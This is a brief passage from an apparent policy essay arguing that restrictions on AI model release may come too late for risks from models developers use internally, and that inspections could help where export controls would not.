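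Restrictions on release can also come too late to address risks from models that companies use internally, which Lawfare points out may include some of the most serious future risks. A developer could comply with every limit on what it sells while its own staff used a more capable model that no regulator had seen. Inspections of the developer might help with this, but export controls and better-patched hospital software would do little.
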